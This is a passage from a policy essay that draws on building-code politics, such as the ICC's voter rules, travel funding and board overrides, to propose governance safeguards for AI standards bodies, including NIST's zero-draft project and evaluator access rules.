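A disclosure rule would require the body to publish each member's employer, clients and travel sponsors. In the example, readers could see whether the consumer group's representative also advised a developer. JTC 21 shows that a standards body can keep even its members' employers private, and the flame retardant campaign shows that public officials may not know who is paying their adviser.

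The ICC's policy on paying for officials to take part has changed since the fight over home sprinklers. The version in force in 2010 let only the ICC, its chapters and government bodies reimburse officials. The International Code Council's *CP#36-09* (2009), as revised in October 2011, lets organisations and individuals give financial assistance to governmental members on certain conditions.

In 2016 ICLEI USA, a network of local governments that works on sustainability, offered officials travel support to attend code hearings. Its *ICLEI Travel Scholarship Application* (2016) required a senior local official to sign a statement that the town would follow the ICC's policy and that there was "no expectation of favorable voting". This safeguard is as weak as the sprinkler coalition's contracts were in 2008.

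Publishing the names and amounts would be more useful, because outsiders could then count the sponsored votes. Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from voting, and there is no good evidence on how often it changes a result. But it takes little effort, and nobody can enforce a cap based on funding without it.

### Closing the register early

The steel companies recruited 230 voters for one meeting and won by four votes, which is strong evidence that late recruitment can decide a result. An AI body that lets officials or members vote could close its voter register before anyone submits a proposal. Neither developers who disliked the access rule nor evaluators who wanted it could then sign up 20 friendly agencies to change the result.

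The evidence for the remedy is thinner, because the International Code Council (ICC) has used its early deadline in only one full cycle. A month before the deadline, the ICC's *The Code Council's 2024-2026 Code Development Cycle Voter Eligibility Requirements and Validation* (2024) reminded governments to join or apply in time. The National Association of Home Builders' *Local Code Officials Have Until March 8 to Apply* (2024) passed this on and encouraged the association's members to contact local offices. The deadline therefore makes lobby groups recruit earlier but doesn't stop them from recruiting.

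### When a board overrules its committee

The example committee could approve the access rule by eight votes to three, and the standards body's board could then remove it as outside the standard's scope. The ICC's board did something similar when it twice took electric-readiness provisions out of the main energy code. If the board had to give written reasons, it would have to explain why it thought the committee was wrong about the scope.

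The energy code offers little evidence that publishing reasons would change the outcome, because the ICC's directors explained their decision and the measures were still removed. Published reasons do at least give opponents something specific to answer. For example, NIST's July 2026 draft on documenting AI covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems, and NIST explained that there was too little literature to build on. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, replied with several research frameworks for documenting whole systems. The group argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact.

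The ICC has a stronger check in its rules for emergency amendments. The International Code Council's *CP#28-05* lets the board adopt such an amendment by a two-thirds vote if there is an immediate threat to health and safety. The board must tell members within ten days and put the amendment to a vote of officials and honorary members at the next annual meeting. An AI standards body could apply the same procedure whenever its board overruled a committee, so that the board's decision would last only if the voters ratified it. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the case for it rests mostly on principle.

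### Paying members who have no company behind them

In the example, the developers need two allies to block the rule by simple majority. They might seek support from the insurer and the company that buys AI systems. The consumer representative has only one vote, but could affect the result by persuading either of those two that the developers' evidence is weak. An unpaid volunteer may not have time to prepare that argument.

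The ICC covers travel only for committee members who represent governments (International Code Council, *Are committee members eligible for travel support?*, 2021). An AI body would need to pay consumer and academic members for their working time as well as their travel. If the work took 16 hours a week, as one participant reported for the energy code, two such members would together work 32 hours a week, about four-fifths of a full-time job. Even at the $800,000 a year that some new AI PhDs earn, their time would cost about $640,000 a year.

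The money should come from the government or from a levy that developers can't withdraw, since a member who relies on a developer's grant would count towards the developers' cap. In Europe, publicly funded consumer and trade union experts are active in JTC 21, which is somewhat encouraging. But their groups can't vote, and it is hard to tell which parts of the standards would have been worse without them.

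### First drafts by public employees

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because other committee members have to argue for each change. JTC 21 spent more than a year arguing over an international text that a Microsoft employee had edited. Public employees could write the first draft instead, and NIST is now trying this.

NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025. According to the project's page, NIST staff ask the public which topics need a standard, publish an outline and expand it into a full draft. They revise the draft in response to comments, then submit it to a private standards body. The pilot covers how to document AI models and the data used to train or test them, and how to test AI systems.

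The documentation draft is further along than the testing draft, which was still only an outline at the end of July 2026. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation draft came out in September 2025. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September.

Public employees won't control the final text. NIST plans to send the documentation draft to INCITS/AI, an American committee led by the private sector. If that committee proposes the draft and the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission accepts it, the usual negotiations begin. Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" at that stage. The eventual standard would be voluntary.

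Suppose NIST's staff had written the access rule in the example and given evaluators 30 days with each model. If changing the draft takes a two-thirds vote, or eight votes, four developers can't cut this to five days by themselves. But they have enough votes to block the standard until the others agree to a shorter period. Having government staff write the first draft therefore works better when no industry has enough votes for a veto.

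A public author may also take a company's point of view. The documentation draft lists what a developer might consider when deciding how much to publish, including accountability, privacy and public trust, but also staff time, release speed and the protection of trade secrets. Amironesei and Dunietz don't classify any of these as a benefit or a drawback, because that depends partly on who is judging. Leaving them unclassified is reasonable for a voluntary guide but would be a weak basis for a legal duty. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for much the same reason, since it lets a company weigh harm to others against its own goals.

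NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff's expertise in testing would make them useful authors. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government. Its tasks include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Although its employees don't work for a developer, they aren't neutral between strict and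 lenient rules.

It is too early to say whether zero drafts produce better or faster standards. The first full draft took 16 months. If NIST submits a final version at the end of 2026 and ISO takes its usual 18 to 36 months, the standard will come out between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

### Repeating the tests

A standards body could refuse to rely on any test result until a second laboratory had repeated the test. The Grenfell insulation and flame retardant cases strongly support such a rule. For example, a repeat of Celotex's test could have exposed the extra boards that the official report omitted.

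To repeat an AI test, a second laboratory needs to know exactly what the first one did. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose: the system they tested, the tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, the resources available and how they checked the results. Leaving out one of these could be as misleading as leaving out the boards. For example, a model that fails to break into a network in an hour may succeed if given a day.

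Evaluators also have to keep some test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. A second public institute could hold the same data and repeat the test without publishing the questions.

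The access rule in the example would make all this easier. If only one evaluator sees a model before release, nobody can check that evaluator's work until the model is public. The rule would need to cover at least two evaluators, and the developer shouldn't choose both.

### What antitrust law can do

The large damages awarded over the steel companies' abuse are good evidence that antitrust law can punish firms for using a standard against a rival. In the example, it might help a small developer if the four large ones wrote an access rule that only they could afford to follow. It would probably not help the public if they voted down an access rule, since no competitor would have lost sales.

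Developers are already working together on standards. OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on a voluntary effort "with or without government support". It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write detailed criteria for checking whether AI systems meet international standards. The 13 initial members were all companies, including Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and Siemens, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks*. The criteria could still be strict, because Mastercard and Siemens buy AI as well as sell products that use it, so they have a reason to want reliable evidence from their suppliers. But if a lenient test suited all 13 members, none of them would have a reason to sue over it.

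Antitrust law could also discourage strict standards. OpenAI wants international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. If the leading developers made such an agreement privately, it could look like competitors restricting output, which the law usually forbids. The legal risk would be lower if the developers gave evidence to a public body and officials made the decision.

### Where AI differs from buildings

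Fire services have counted deaths in burning buildings for decades, while governments are still working out how to record AI failures. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, which lists collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities as areas for future work. Seat caps, disclosure and an early registration deadline don't depend on loss records, so they would work as well for AI as for buildings. Public funding for consumer representatives would help less at first, because they couldn't cite statistics that nobody has collected. Written reasons would also be harder to check. If a board removed the access rule and said the risk was too small to justify it, nobody could check that claim against the number of accidents.

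There is no agreed test of whether an AI model is safe. NIST says its testing draft will offer a general framework and won't focus on specific methods. In August 2026 it published another draft, which shows organisations how to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A third draft covers measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. Schlenoff pointed out in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit* that in early 2026 there were no consensus standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

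A second laboratory can repeat an AI test, but matching results wouldn't show that the model was safe, since both laboratories might have missed the same danger. For now, it is easier for a standard to require developers to allow and describe testing than to set a pass mark. The access rule suits this situation because the committee can approve it without deciding which test is best.

The pace of AI development is a bigger problem for the code bodies' methods. Building Design+Construction reports that the ICC recently added a second round of committee hearings to its three-year cycle so that people could examine proposals in more depth. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release nine during one cycle. International AI standards can take even longer to update. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that committees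 typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start sooner.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for auditing AI do more harm than good, because a standard written today is unlikely to be adequate in a year. They want a permanent board that keeps updating its methods. They also point out that financial auditors get wide access to a company's records without publishing its secrets. The access rule would require developers to allow similar access.

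The ICC's registration deadline wouldn't suit such a fast process because it fell 26 months before the final online vote. In that time, a developer on the same schedule would release about six models. An AI standards body could instead close its register once a year, before it invited proposals. The ICC's emergency procedure would suit AI better than its normal cycle, because a board could act within weeks and ask the voters to ratify the change later. Funding rules and disclosure would matter more with a small permanent board, since a company would have fewer people to win over.

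Because AI has few leading developers, a seat cap would be easier to apply, since everyone knows who the main companies are, but rivalry would be a less reliable check. Steel and plastic conduit makers had opposite interests in the code, whereas an access rule would burden all the leading AI developers. The four developer seats could go to most of the companies that matter, leaving no competitor of similar size to argue the other side. Antitrust law would therefore catch fewer of the problems in AI. Business customers could partly replace the missing rivals, and in the example the customer's vote might decide the result.

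Local inspectors are the part of the building code system that would be hardest to reproduce for AI. They enforce the code and supply thousands of experienced voters, and AI has no comparable workforce. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that governing AI agents well will take deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. A final vote by officials could still keep companies from deciding their own rules, but the officials would have less experience and would depend more on evidence from developers and evaluators.

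CAISSI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to let it test a model. Under the access rule, developers that had to follow the standard could not refuse, but the rule would cover only the period before release. An AI system can change a great deal afterwards. For instance, a developer might connect an existing model to new tools and let it spend money or run other programs. Narayanan and colleagues recommended that government agencies retest systems as they change. The committee could require access again after every major change, but usually only the developer would know that a change had been made.
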